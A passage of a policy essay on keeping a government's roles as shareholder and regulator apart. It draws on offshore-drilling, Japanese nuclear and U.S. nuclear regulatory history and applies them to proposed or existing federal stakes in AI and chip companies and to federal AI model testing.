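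### Oil revenue and rig inspections

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 to lease the seabed to oil companies, collect the government's share of the revenue and oversee safety on the rigs. Under most offshore leases the government takes at least an eighth of the value of the oil, so it earns at least $125 million from a well that produces $1 billion of oil and nothing from a well that its own inspectors keep closed. Financially, this arrangement is closer to the cut the government negotiated from Nvidia's chip sales to China than to a shareholding.

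On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which concluded that the Minerals Management Service had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the start (quoted in Safety+Health, *Blame to go around*). Bob Graham, a co-chair of the commission, said the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety" (ENR, *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*).

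The commission's examples fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, because the commission found that the service lacked money, technical expertise and adequate regulations. The service considered making companies adopt formal safety management systems in 1991, then relied on voluntary industry standards for almost two decades. It had no rule on how to carry out the pressure test that BP's crew misread on the day of the explosion. Four days before the explosion, it approved BP's plan for temporarily closing the well the same day BP submitted it. An engineer who approves a plan too quickly may be protecting the government's revenue or may not know enough to question the plan.

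The Interior Department reorganized in two stages. In 2010 it moved revenue collection to a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue. In 2011 it divided the remaining work between two bureaus, one for leasing and environmental reviews and one, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, for safety. Graham and his co-chair had objected during the first stage that every division still reported to the same senior official. The second stage only partly met their objection, since both new bureaus reported to the same assistant secretary.

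Interior made safety management systems mandatory in October 2010, a year before the safety bureau opened in the second stage of the split. The bureau tightened the rules on controlling wells in 2016, loosened them in 2019 and tightened them again in 2023, each time under a different president. In 2016 Congress's auditors concluded that the bureau's internal restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigation and enforcement.

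### The reunion of 2026

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new agency. The Department of the Interior argues in the order that the two bureaus duplicated management, computer systems and support staff, and that the 2010 disaster was caused by companies' operational failures rather than by the way the government had organized its regulators. All the safety rules adopted since the disaster remain in force.

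The argument that company mistakes caused the Deepwater Horizon disaster is partly right. According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the National Commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. But the commission also called for fundamental changes to the regulator's structure to give it more political autonomy and technical expertise. Companies make mistakes in almost every industrial accident, and governments employ inspectors to catch those mistakes.

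Former investigators warned that the Interior Department's merger of offshore energy agencies could weaken safety and environmental oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Leading Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

Burgum left the revenue office outside the new agency, under a different assistant secretary, "to avoid any future potential conflicts of interest". So even a department that wanted fewer divisions kept revenue collection separate from rig inspection. This is the part of the 2010 separation most relevant to a government shareholding.

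The order says that the department inspected oil and gas structures about 11,980 times in 2025, or about nine times for each of the nearly 1,300 offshore structures. The order gives no figures for accidents, violations or fines, so the inspection count is evidence that the safety bureau was active but not that it was effective.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had its own name, staff and director, but it belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. The French approvals directorate in the Neny case similarly shared a ministry with the telephone network. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission advised Japan's cabinet and was supposed to provide a second check.

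In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), the first independent commission of inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament, found that NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce this risk, but gave it no specific instructions to do so.

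The commission described a similar failure over earthquakes. After Japan adopted new seismic guidelines in 2006, NISA asked operators to check their older reactors. TEPCO let its own deadline slip from 2009 to 2016, and by the time of the accident it had made none of the required reinforcements to the three reactors that melted. NISA knew that reinforcement was necessary but left the work to the company.

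The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry, told operators that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for that decision. The inquiry called the relationship between regulators and TEPCO "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The commission had no duty to promote nuclear power, so the ministry's conflicting roles cannot fully explain the capture. Both regulators also depended on the industry for knowledge.

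In September 2012 Japan replaced the two bodies with a Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five members, with the Diet's consent, for five-year terms. The authority is attached to the Environment Ministry, but the minister cannot direct its decisions. Most of its first staff came from the old regulators, and the law restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power.

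Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority introduced much stricter rules in 2013 and applied them to existing reactors as well as new ones. By the end of 2024, 14 reactors had restarted, compared with 54 in service before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. In 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant because of security failures, and lifted the ban in late 2023. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because the operator could not rule out an active fault underneath it.

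These are the clearest signs of tougher regulation in any of the three cases. They are weaker evidence about accidents, because a reactor that is shut down is unlikely to melt down. The Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, a later review by a Japanese think tank, also questioned how Japan regulates. It contrasted "homework style" regulation, in which officials set tasks and treat a company that completes them as safe, with the American approach of setting an objective and letting the operator decide how to reach it. Even a strict regulator that uses the homework style can miss a danger that its tasks don't cover.

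### The effect of the disasters

The American oil and Japanese nuclear reforms followed disasters that also brought new rules, more money and intense public attention. Any of these could have made regulators stricter without a split. The three Japanese examples of strictness since 2012 depend on new rules as well as on the authority's independence, and no comparable Japanese regulator stayed inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so there is no case to compare them with.

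The AEC is the most useful case for isolating the effect of separation, because Congress split it four years before Three Mile Island. Between 1975 and 1979 the NRC had a clearer mandate but regulated much the same plants with much the same people and procedures. GAO and the presidential inquiry into the accident both found that too little had changed. This suggests that separation alone does little in its first few years, though it doesn't rule out a slower effect.

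An agency's attitude can also change before its structure does. In October 1971 the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told an industry meeting that the agency would no longer fight the industry's battles and would act as "a referee serving the public interest". The AEC then held 135 days of public hearings on emergency cooling, which produced a somewhat stricter rule. By the time Congress passed the 1974 law, the AEC was already regulating differently than it had in 1956.

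The 2026 merger offers a rare chance to study the effect of combining agencies, because Interior has merged two bureaus while leaving the safety rules in place. Researchers could compare inspections, violations and fines per structure before and after July 2026. If all three fell while staffing and the number of rigs stayed the same, the merger would be a plausible cause. But staffing may change, and serious offshore accidents are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that the merger hadn't made drilling less safe.

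### Expertise and dependence on the industry

The main practical objection to a split is that the new regulator may not find enough qualified people. In 1957 the staff of the AEC's oversight committee studied the idea of separate agencies and advised against it for this reason. The objection made sense when few people outside the government understood reactors, and it applies to frontier AI now because many of the people best able to test models work for the companies that make them.

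But an agency with both roles can also lack expertise. The Minerals Management Service had leasing, revenue and safety staff, and the National Commission still found that the companies outmatched it. At the AEC, licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent between 1965 and 1970, while the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent. Keeping the functions together avoids some duplication but does not ensure that an agency hires enough inspectors. A split can help a regulator argue for money because legislators can see how much of the budget goes to safety.

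A separate regulator can still depend on the industry, as the NRC did when it left utilities to report their own deficiencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had no promotional role, yet it missed General Motors' defective ignition switches. Officials may also expect to work for the companies later. According to Patteson (2026), in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*, Matt Giacona, the acting head of the new Marine Minerals Administration, was due to leave at the start of September 2026 for Halliburton, one of the three companies the National Commission had blamed for the blowout. Such moves are legal and common, and they can happen under any structure.

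The opposite worry is that a regulator with no interest in an industry's success will be too cautious. The nuclear industry often made this complaint about the NRC, and utilities ordered no new American reactors for decades after 1978. But the time needed to get a construction permit had already risen under the AEC, from about one year in 1965 to over 18 months by 1970, and the cost of nuclear plants also discouraged orders. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. This makes the NRC consider the harm from delay without making it responsible for promoting the industry.

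*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a July 2026 study by the Innovation Reform Project, finds that recent changes at the NRC are making licensing more efficient. It warns that going much further could damage the agency's independence and public confidence in it, which the study considers necessary for the industry's growth. Developers may therefore benefit more from a safety regulator that people trust than from a friendly one.

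### Which parts of a split mattered

The three new regulators differed in how far they stood from the people who promoted the industry.

| Feature | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (U.S.) | Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (U.S.) | Nuclear Regulation Authority (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President and Senate choose five members for staggered terms | Interior secretary chooses one director | Prime minister and parliament choose five members for fixed terms |
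| Reporting line | Outside any department | Same assistant secretary as the leasing bureau | Attached to the Environment Ministry, which cannot direct its decisions |
| Staff | Mostly from the AEC | Mostly from the Minerals Management Service | Mostly from the old regulators, with limits on returning to promoters |
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Secretary's order | Act of parliament |

Who the regulators reported to probably mattered most. The AEC gave its regulators a separate office, director and budget, and NISA was a distinct agency within its ministry, but both sets of regulators answered to someone responsible for promoting the industry. The offshore safety bureau still had part of this problem after 2011. The NRC and Japan's current authority, by contrast, make final licensing decisions themselves, subject to court review.

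A separate budget helps a regulator only if it covers what the regulator needs. The AEC's regulators received their own operating budget in 1971, but the agency spent the safety research money they needed on the breeder reactor. An AI regulator would have a similar problem if it had to ask a department promoting the industry for the computing power to test models. Funding can still be unstable after a split. Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds in the early 2000s, when it expected a wave of reactor applications, and the agency shrank again when the wave did not come, according to the Innovation Reform Project.

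All three regulators inherited most of their staff, so a change of employer did not quickly change how people worked. One reason is that an inspector who expects a promotion from the industry ministry in three years has an incentive not to offend it now. Japan's restriction on returning to the old ministries addresses this, but it may also make officials reluctant to join.

GAO thought a single administrator would set goals and settle problems faster than the NRC's five commissioners, but that policy would change more sharply with each new administrator. It preferred a commission for making policy, provided the chairman had enough authority to run the agency.

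How long the arrangements lasted depended on their legal basis. Interior secretaries created the offshore safety bureau by order and abolished it the same way about 15 years later, without a vote in Congress. The NRC was created by statute. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that both the NRC and the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's other work, survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

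## How far one government can keep the two roles apart

Even when a government puts its ownership and regulatory roles in separate agencies, both agencies share one treasury and, in the United States, one chief executive. The owner's side can still influence the regulator through instructions, information, the regulator's budget and its officials' careers. Stronger forms of separation block more of these routes.

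### Degrees of separation

The weakest arrangement gives the two roles to different officials in one department. The department can bar its investment staff from the licensing files and punish violations, which limits leaks and casual favors. But the secretary can still instruct both teams, read their files, set their budgets and decide promotions. The European Court of Justice refused to treat two directorates of one French ministry as independent of each other.

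If one department holds the shares and another regulates the company, the owner and the regulator have no common boss below the president. A treasury secretary who wanted OpenAI's model cleared would have to ask the commerce secretary, who could refuse, and the request might leave a record. But cabinet members trade favors, and both departments' budget requests pass through the same White House office before they reach Congress. The federal government split the roles this way when it owned part of General Motors, with the Treasury holding the shares and the Transportation Department regulating car safety.

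A separate holding body takes the shares away from every department that has a policy to promote. Congress set up a similar arrangement for federal employees' retirement savings. Private managers run the stock funds of the Thrift Savings Plan, and the law forbids the federal board that oversees the plan from voting the shares. But those savings belong to the employees, so the government gains nothing when the shares rise. A fund that paid dividends to every household would give a president a political reason to protect those dividends, whoever managed the fund.

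The federal government has no such body for its Intel shares, although the sovereign wealth fund that Hassett described could become one. Moving the shares there might be awkward, because Intel says the Commerce Department may transfer them only through broadly syndicated offerings, in which banks sell shares to many investors. Congress could probably get around this, since the department may amend the contract on its own to comply with new federal law.

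Within one state, the two roles are furthest apart when the regulator is independent, meaning the government of the day can neither instruct its heads nor freely dismiss them. Edwards and Waverman's telephone study suggests that such independence can remove most of the bias toward a state-owned company. But the government still chooses the regulator's heads, and the regulator's staff may hope to work later for the companies or for the department that owns the shares.

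A reviewer with no ownership stake, such as a court, a foreign regulator or an outside laboratory, can also check a regulator's decision. This doesn't stop an owner from pressing the regulator, but it makes doing so riskier if the reviewer can see the evidence. Review often comes too late to help a company that has already lost months of sales.

The table shows which routes each arrangement leaves open.

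| Arrangement | Instructions | Information | Budget | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different officials in one department | Open, through the secretary | Partly blocked | Open | Open |
| Different departments | Open, through the president | Mostly blocked | Open, through the White House | Partly blocked |
| Separate holding body | Open, through the president | Mostly blocked | Open, through the White House | Mostly blocked |
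| Independent regulator | Blocked while the law protects its heads | Blocked unless it shares | Blocked if it has its own income | Partly blocked |
| Outside reviewer | Blocked | Depends on access to the files | Blocked if someone else pays | Mostly blocked |

### Who does what in Washington

The U.S. government mostly uses the weakest arrangement. The Commerce Department does four of the seven jobs in the next table.

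| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Holding the Intel shares | Commerce Department |
| Using the vetoes over U.S. Steel | Commerce's under secretary for international trade |
| Controlling exports of chips and AI models | Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Testing new AI models | A center in Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology |
| Holding the MP Materials shares | Defense Department |
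| Deciding which models the June 2026 executive order covers | Director of the National Security Agency, in the Defense Department |
| Protecting consumers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |

The National Security Agency's role also has a conflict, though it does not involve shares. Under the order, the agency's director sets the classified standard for a model's hacking abilities and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency has the expertise to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments.

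These centers take no money from the developers, so they would have no stake in whether a model falls under the order. But they work under contract to the Defense Department. If the government owned shares in OpenAI, the reviewers would depend on a part-owner of the developer for their income.

The formal division of jobs also omits some officials who take part in decisions about AI. The Treasury does not oversee AI testing, but Amazon's contact when it had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The White House's first discussions of how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos model included Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If a rule had moved OpenAI's shares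 to the Treasury, the head of the department that held them would have been part of those discussions.

### The Commerce Department's several roles

In August 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called Lutnick before announcing a sale of new stock. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reports that Lutnick approved of the sale, which grew from $15 billion to $20 billion, and that the government decided not to take part. The sale would reduce the government's stake from 9.9 percent to about 9.5 percent at a price of about $97 a share, which is implied by the 375 percent gain Semafor gives.

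Chief executives often consult a large shareholder before a sale like this, and Intel's contract describes no federal veto over one. But Tan had reasons to want Lutnick's goodwill as a regulator as well as a shareholder, and he reached Lutnick in both roles with one phone call.

David Shapiro, the government's director at U.S. Steel, appears to have worked on the Intel deal too. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department lawyer of that name pressed Intel to accept the deal.

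The Commerce Department both promotes AI companies and tests their models. Its testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evaluates models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the center has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. When Lutnick renamed an earlier version of the center in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). If the department accepted shares in OpenAI, its staff would be testing models from a company it partly owned and from four companies it didn't.

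The center has little protection against pressure from above. Its duties are not written into law, according to Transformer, so a secretary could change them. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* reported that the administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and that the next resigned after about three months.

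The center's work has also become harder for outsiders to check. Administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on models while they put the June order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without published results or criteria, a rival could not show that the center had treated an OpenAI model more leniently than the rival's model.

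In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The move would put them further from the department that holds Intel's shares but closer to the president. Some people quoted by ABC News thought it might bring the center more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry.

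### The dispute over Megaspeed

Other departments can object to how Commerce uses its powers, but they may not be able to change the result. In 2024, Commerce's agents began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *After Jensen Huang is Howard Lutnick the prime target of national security* (Tian, 2026), a critical commentary, cites a Financial Times report that the State, Treasury, Energy and Defense departments later wanted Commerce to put Megaspeed on its export blacklist. The commentary also says Commerce added no company to the list for more than a year.

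In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former Commerce officials also accuse the department of failing to act on evidence of chip smuggling. The allegations are not evidence of an owner's bias, because a purely financial motive would favor stricter enforcement. The government takes a share of Nvidia's licensed sales to China but would probably get nothing from smuggled chips. Commerce may have had diplomatic or commercial reasons for holding back.

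The episode is more useful as evidence about separation between departments. If four departments could not get Commerce to blacklist a company on national security grounds, they would be unlikely to stop Commerce from clearing a model too quickly. Giving the shares to another department would remove one motive for bias, but Commerce would still control the decision.

### Owner and regulator under one president

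The president can instruct the heads of all these departments, and since 2025 has claimed similar authority over agencies that Congress set up to be independent. The order of February 18, 2025, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), covers all four routes of influence:

- **Instructions.** Independent agencies must send significant draft rules to the White House for review. Federal employees may not put forward an official reading of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's.
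- **Information.** Their chairs must consult regularly with White House offices, and each agency must appoint a White House liaison.
- **Budget.** The White House budget director may adjust their spending to fit the president's priorities, and may block money for particular activities if the law allows.
- **Careers.** The budget director sets performance standards for the agencies' heads and reports on them to the president.

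A president who wanted to protect shares in OpenAI could therefore do so without publicly telling the FTC to drop a consumer protection case. The budget director could withhold money from that kind of investigation, or the attorney general could interpret the law to mean that OpenAI had done nothing wrong. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

Until 2026, the heads of such agencies had some protection from dismissal if they resisted. Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, saying their service was inconsistent with his priorities. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their removals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v.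 Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that FTC commissioners' protection from removal was unconstitutional. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had upheld the same protection. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the officials who use it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution's text, its history and 140 years of practice supported Congress.

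The majority's reasoning is also an argument against strict separation. Voters cannot remove a commissioner, so they may have nobody to punish if a commission handles AI badly. They can vote against a president whose officials favored a company in the government's portfolio, but only if they find out.

On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook keep her job while she challenged her removal. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor But Preserves the Fed’s Independence* says the majority saw the Fed as continuing a tradition, dating to the country's first national banks, of protecting monetary policy from political interference. An AI regulator would have little basis for claiming to be part of that tradition.

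Congress can therefore probably no longer bar the president from freely dismissing the heads of a federal AI regulator if that regulator can block a model. The Court left open whether bodies that use "no part of the executive power" may keep their protection from dismissal. A center that only tested models and published the results might qualify, but it could not block a release.

The ruling also threatens the part of the Sanders bill, introduced 11 days earlier, that would allow members of its commission to be removed only for the same three reasons as in the FTC's law. A court might well decide that the commission exercises executive power, and a president who disliked how it voted its shares could then replace its members.

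The same problem exists in nuclear power, where the regulator has been separate since 1975. CSIS's account of federal equity investments includes an $80 billion agreement with Westinghouse and two other companies to build reactors, in which the administration promised to help with permits and reduce regulatory hurdles. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether to license those reactors, and after *Slaughter* the president can probably also fire its commissioners at will.

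Separation still helps if presidents step in only occasionally. In the earlier example of 20 reviews, suppose the regulator ignored the state's shares, but a president who gave them full weight took over one review in four. A 5 percent stake would then change about one decision in 47 instead of one in 12, and a 50 percent stake would change about four of the 20 instead of 17. The stake's true effect could be larger, because the cases that reached a president would tend to involve the most money.

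### Governments that already hold such shares

In China, one regulator helped set up a fund that holds shares in companies the regulator oversees. The Cyberspace Administration of China polices online content and reviews generative AI services before they reach the public. In 2017 it launched the China Internet Investment Fund with the finance ministry. State-backed companies connected with the fund have bought 1 percent stakes in subsidiaries that run major Chinese platforms. Weibo, a social network, has told investors that the holder of one such stake can appoint a director to its subsidiary's three-member board and veto certain decisions about content. In 2021 a similar company bought 1 percent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and named one of the subsidiary's directors.

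A 1 percent stake in a subsidiary earns the state very little, so it gives the regulator almost no financial reason to favor the company. The special rights attached to the stake matter more, as with U.S. Steel's golden share. Moving these stakes to a separate body would remove the conflict but defeat their purpose, which is to give the state a say inside the company.

In Abu Dhabi, one person holds both roles. MGX, an investment company that the emirate launched in 2024, invested in OpenAI that October. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. He also chairs the council that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 to develop its AI policy. The Emirati market is too small for local rules to change OpenAI's value much, but the conflict is sharper at G42, a large Abu Dhabi AI company that Sheikh Tahnoon also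 chairs.

The French state owns part of Mistral, France's leading developer of general-purpose AI models, but Mistral's most important regulator is outside the French government. Bpifrance, a public investment bank, has been a shareholder since 2023. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, and a French minister can neither instruct the Commission nor cut its budget alone.

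France can still influence the law itself. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the French, German and Italian governments jointly argued that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead of stricter binding rules. Germany and Italy were not among Mistral's known shareholders, so a government could want this without owning shares in the company. But France's position would have benefited its own investment in Mistral, and moving enforcement to Brussels did not remove that conflict of interest.

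### Courts and Congress

The most detailed account of how the government obtained its Intel shares comes from Paisner's shareholder lawsuit. Stan, summarizing documents that WIRED reported in November 2026, describes a call in which Shapiro warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary prepared for the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but added that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. The proposed terms were described as unattractive in the board's minutes, and the directors approved the deal two days later.

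Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A federal judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026. The lawsuit has already made public what Commerce told Intel shortly before investing in it. But this took about 15 months, and a court reviewing a delayed AI model would have to move much faster to be useful. Congress has also exempted export controls from most court review.

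Congress can question officials, cut budgets and write duties into law, but individual members often start with letters, which officials can ignore. In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican who chairs the Intelligence Committee, urged Lutnick to have Commerce investigate Megaspeed more carefully, according to Tian. The company was still not on the blacklist when Tian wrote in November 2026, although Congress had begun to investigate by then. The letter to Commerce that the Senate Banking Committee published did not reverse the Intel deal either.

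Some steps would need only ordinary legislation. Congress could write the testing center's duties into law, require it to publish its results, and forbid any department to hold shares in a company it regulates. None of these laws would limit the president's power to remove officials, so none would conflict with *Slaughter*.

### States and foreign regulators

State attorneys general, such as the 42 investigating OpenAI, are harder for a president to influence than any federal regulator. Voters elect most of them separately from the governor, so in many states even the governor cannot dismiss the official who sues companies on the public's behalf. State governments own shares in listed AI companies through employee pension funds, but attorneys general usually do not manage those funds.

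The federal government can still weaken the states as regulators. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the commerce secretary to identify the laws that were too burdensome. If the Commerce Department held shares in OpenAI, its secretary would be helping to choose which state rules on OpenAI the federal government challenged.

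Foreign regulators are even further from the president's control. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, restrict their models in Europe and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The Commission could keep an unsafe OpenAI model out of Europe if American officials had cleared it too quickly. But it has no power to help Anthropic if those officials hold up an Anthropic model in the United States. American companies may also suspect the Commission of favoring European developers such as Mistral.

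A federal shareholding could also lead the European Commission to investigate under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which covers financial support from non-EU governments that distorts competition in Europe. Intel, which made 76 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder could expose it to foreign subsidy laws. OpenAI's case would differ because it would be giving the government shares, not selling them. The Commission would have more to investigate if Washington gave OpenAI something in return, such as an exclusive right priced below its market value.

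## The case that ownership would strengthen AI regulation

Supporters of public ownership agree that shares change how a government treats an AI company, but many of them expect the change to protect the public. Their argument has four premises:

- An owner can see inside a company, while outside officials know much less than its managers.
- An owner can vote to slow the company down, and can act sooner than officials who have to write a rule.
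- A private company will cut costs in harmful ways that no rule covers.
- A government answers for the whole public, so it has to count the harm as well as the profit.

If all four hold, joining the two roles could protect the public better than separating them.

### Votes or dividends

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a June 2026 New York Times op-ed, Bernie Sanders argued that the public should own part of the AI companies because they trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He wrote that with votes and half the seats on each board, the government could "block decisions that hurt our citizens" and push for policies that help them. When he introduced the bill, he added that Americans must have "the ability to slow it down", according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7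 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill sets no safety standards and relies on the government's votes and directors to protect the public.

Two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, came up with the idea of a tax paid in shares. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they reject the voluntary deals that Trump and Altman prefer. They expect those deals to produce non-voting stakes "negotiated behind closed doors", and they call the deals a way of bribing Trump to stall regulation. Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership in principle but not a 50 percent stake, according to an AP report cited by Euronews (2026).

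The voluntary version would mainly pay households a dividend, and its supporters don't claim that it would improve regulation. If Trump is right that a share of the gains would make Americans like AI better, they may also be less likely to press for regulation.

### What an owner can see

A shareholder in a listed company mostly sees what the company publishes. Shareholders can sometimes demand records, as Paisner did at Intel, but he obtained the minutes after the board had approved the deal. A government with 5 percent of OpenAI and no board seat would learn little about unreleased models.

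A director sees internal information such as budgets and plans, but depends on managers to provide it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. An inspector with legal powers can demand test results, question engineers, run separate tests and penalize a company for lying.

An inspector has to know what to ask for. A director might hear in March that the company plans to halve its safety team in September, which an inspector testing the current model would miss. This is the best argument for giving the state a seat on the board. But a law could require every developer to report such plans, including those in which the state owns no shares. A proposed California ballot measure would do something close to this, according to the state Attorney General's summary. Companies would have to submit safety plans to a new commission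 and notify it before expanding a system's capabilities, and the commission could limit the expansion if the plan was inadequate.

A federal director's knowledge would also have to reach the officials who review models. Directors must normally keep company information confidential, and the Sanders bill sets no procedure for passing it to a regulator. The commission's annual public report on its directors' work would omit material nonpublic information. Board seats would therefore give regulators this inside information only if Congress also let directors pass it on, which would exceed the limits the OECD recommends on what officials may share.

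### Whether directors could stop a release

Under ordinary American company law, directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, even if one shareholder chose them. They still have wide latitude to be cautious, because courts seldom second-guess a board that delays a product to avoid lawsuits or damage to its reputation. Caution is harder to justify when the harm would fall on outsiders and not the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects. These directors can already give weight to safety, but they don't have to put it first.

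The U.S. Senate bill would protect federal directors who put its five goals ahead of profit. The goals include public safety and financial solvency, and the bill does not rank them. A director who wanted an early release to keep the company solvent would have the same legal protection as one who wanted a delay for safety.

Half the board seats would also give the government less power to stop a release than Sanders suggests. A tied vote defeats a motion, so federal directors could block a model if the company needed the board's approval to release it. But if the chief executive could release models without that approval, federal directors would need a majority to stop one. In that case, the commission would first have to get the company to change its rules, or Congress would have to require a board vote on every major release.

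Even a board with full legal control may not be able to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then controlled the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A federal commission would have more political backing than that board, but it would depend on the same engineers.

Matt Bruenig, defending the Sanders bill for the People's Policy Project (2026), argues that ownership gives "more fine-tuned control" than regulation and works in real time. His examples are Trump's first-term order halting the outsourcing of some technology jobs at the Tennessee Valley Authority, and Trump's veto of a U.S. Steel plant closure. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) agree about speed in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. They note that a federal clean energy fund took two years to commit its grants,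 while the administration acted on the Illinois steel plant within months of getting its rights over U.S. Steel.

But neither of Bruenig's cases involved ordinary minority shares. The federal government owns all of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and its power over U.S. Steel comes from a special veto. Both decisions also protected visible local jobs, not people harmed by a product.

Regulators can also act quickly. Bruenig himself points out that Trump shut down Anthropic's Fable model "with the flick of a pen" without owning a share. His stronger argument is that ownership allows more precise intervention. The export controls ended up cutting off every customer, whereas a director might have persuaded the company to disable one dangerous feature. But a regulator with the power to set conditions on a release could also get that feature disabled.

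### When private owners cut too much

The economic case for public ownership rests on the fact that rules and contracts cannot cover everything. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should provide a service itself instead of paying a private company to do it, and applies its answer to prisons. A contract can specify the number of guards but not everything that makes a prison safe.

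In their model, a private contractor can cut costs in any way the contract allows, without asking permission, and keeps the savings. A government manager needs approval for changes and receives only part of the gain. The contractor therefore has a stronger incentive both to cut costs and to improve quality. But it cuts costs too far, because it ignores the damage to aspects of quality that the contract doesn't cover.

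Suppose an AI developer can save $100 million by dropping a safety test that no rule requires, but dropping it would cause $300 million in expected harm to outsiders. The developer can save another $100 million through a harmless improvement in how it uses its chips. A private developer does both, so society loses $200 million on the test and gains $100 million on the chips. A government-run developer whose managers gain nothing from savings does neither, which leaves society $100 million better off than it would be with the private developer.

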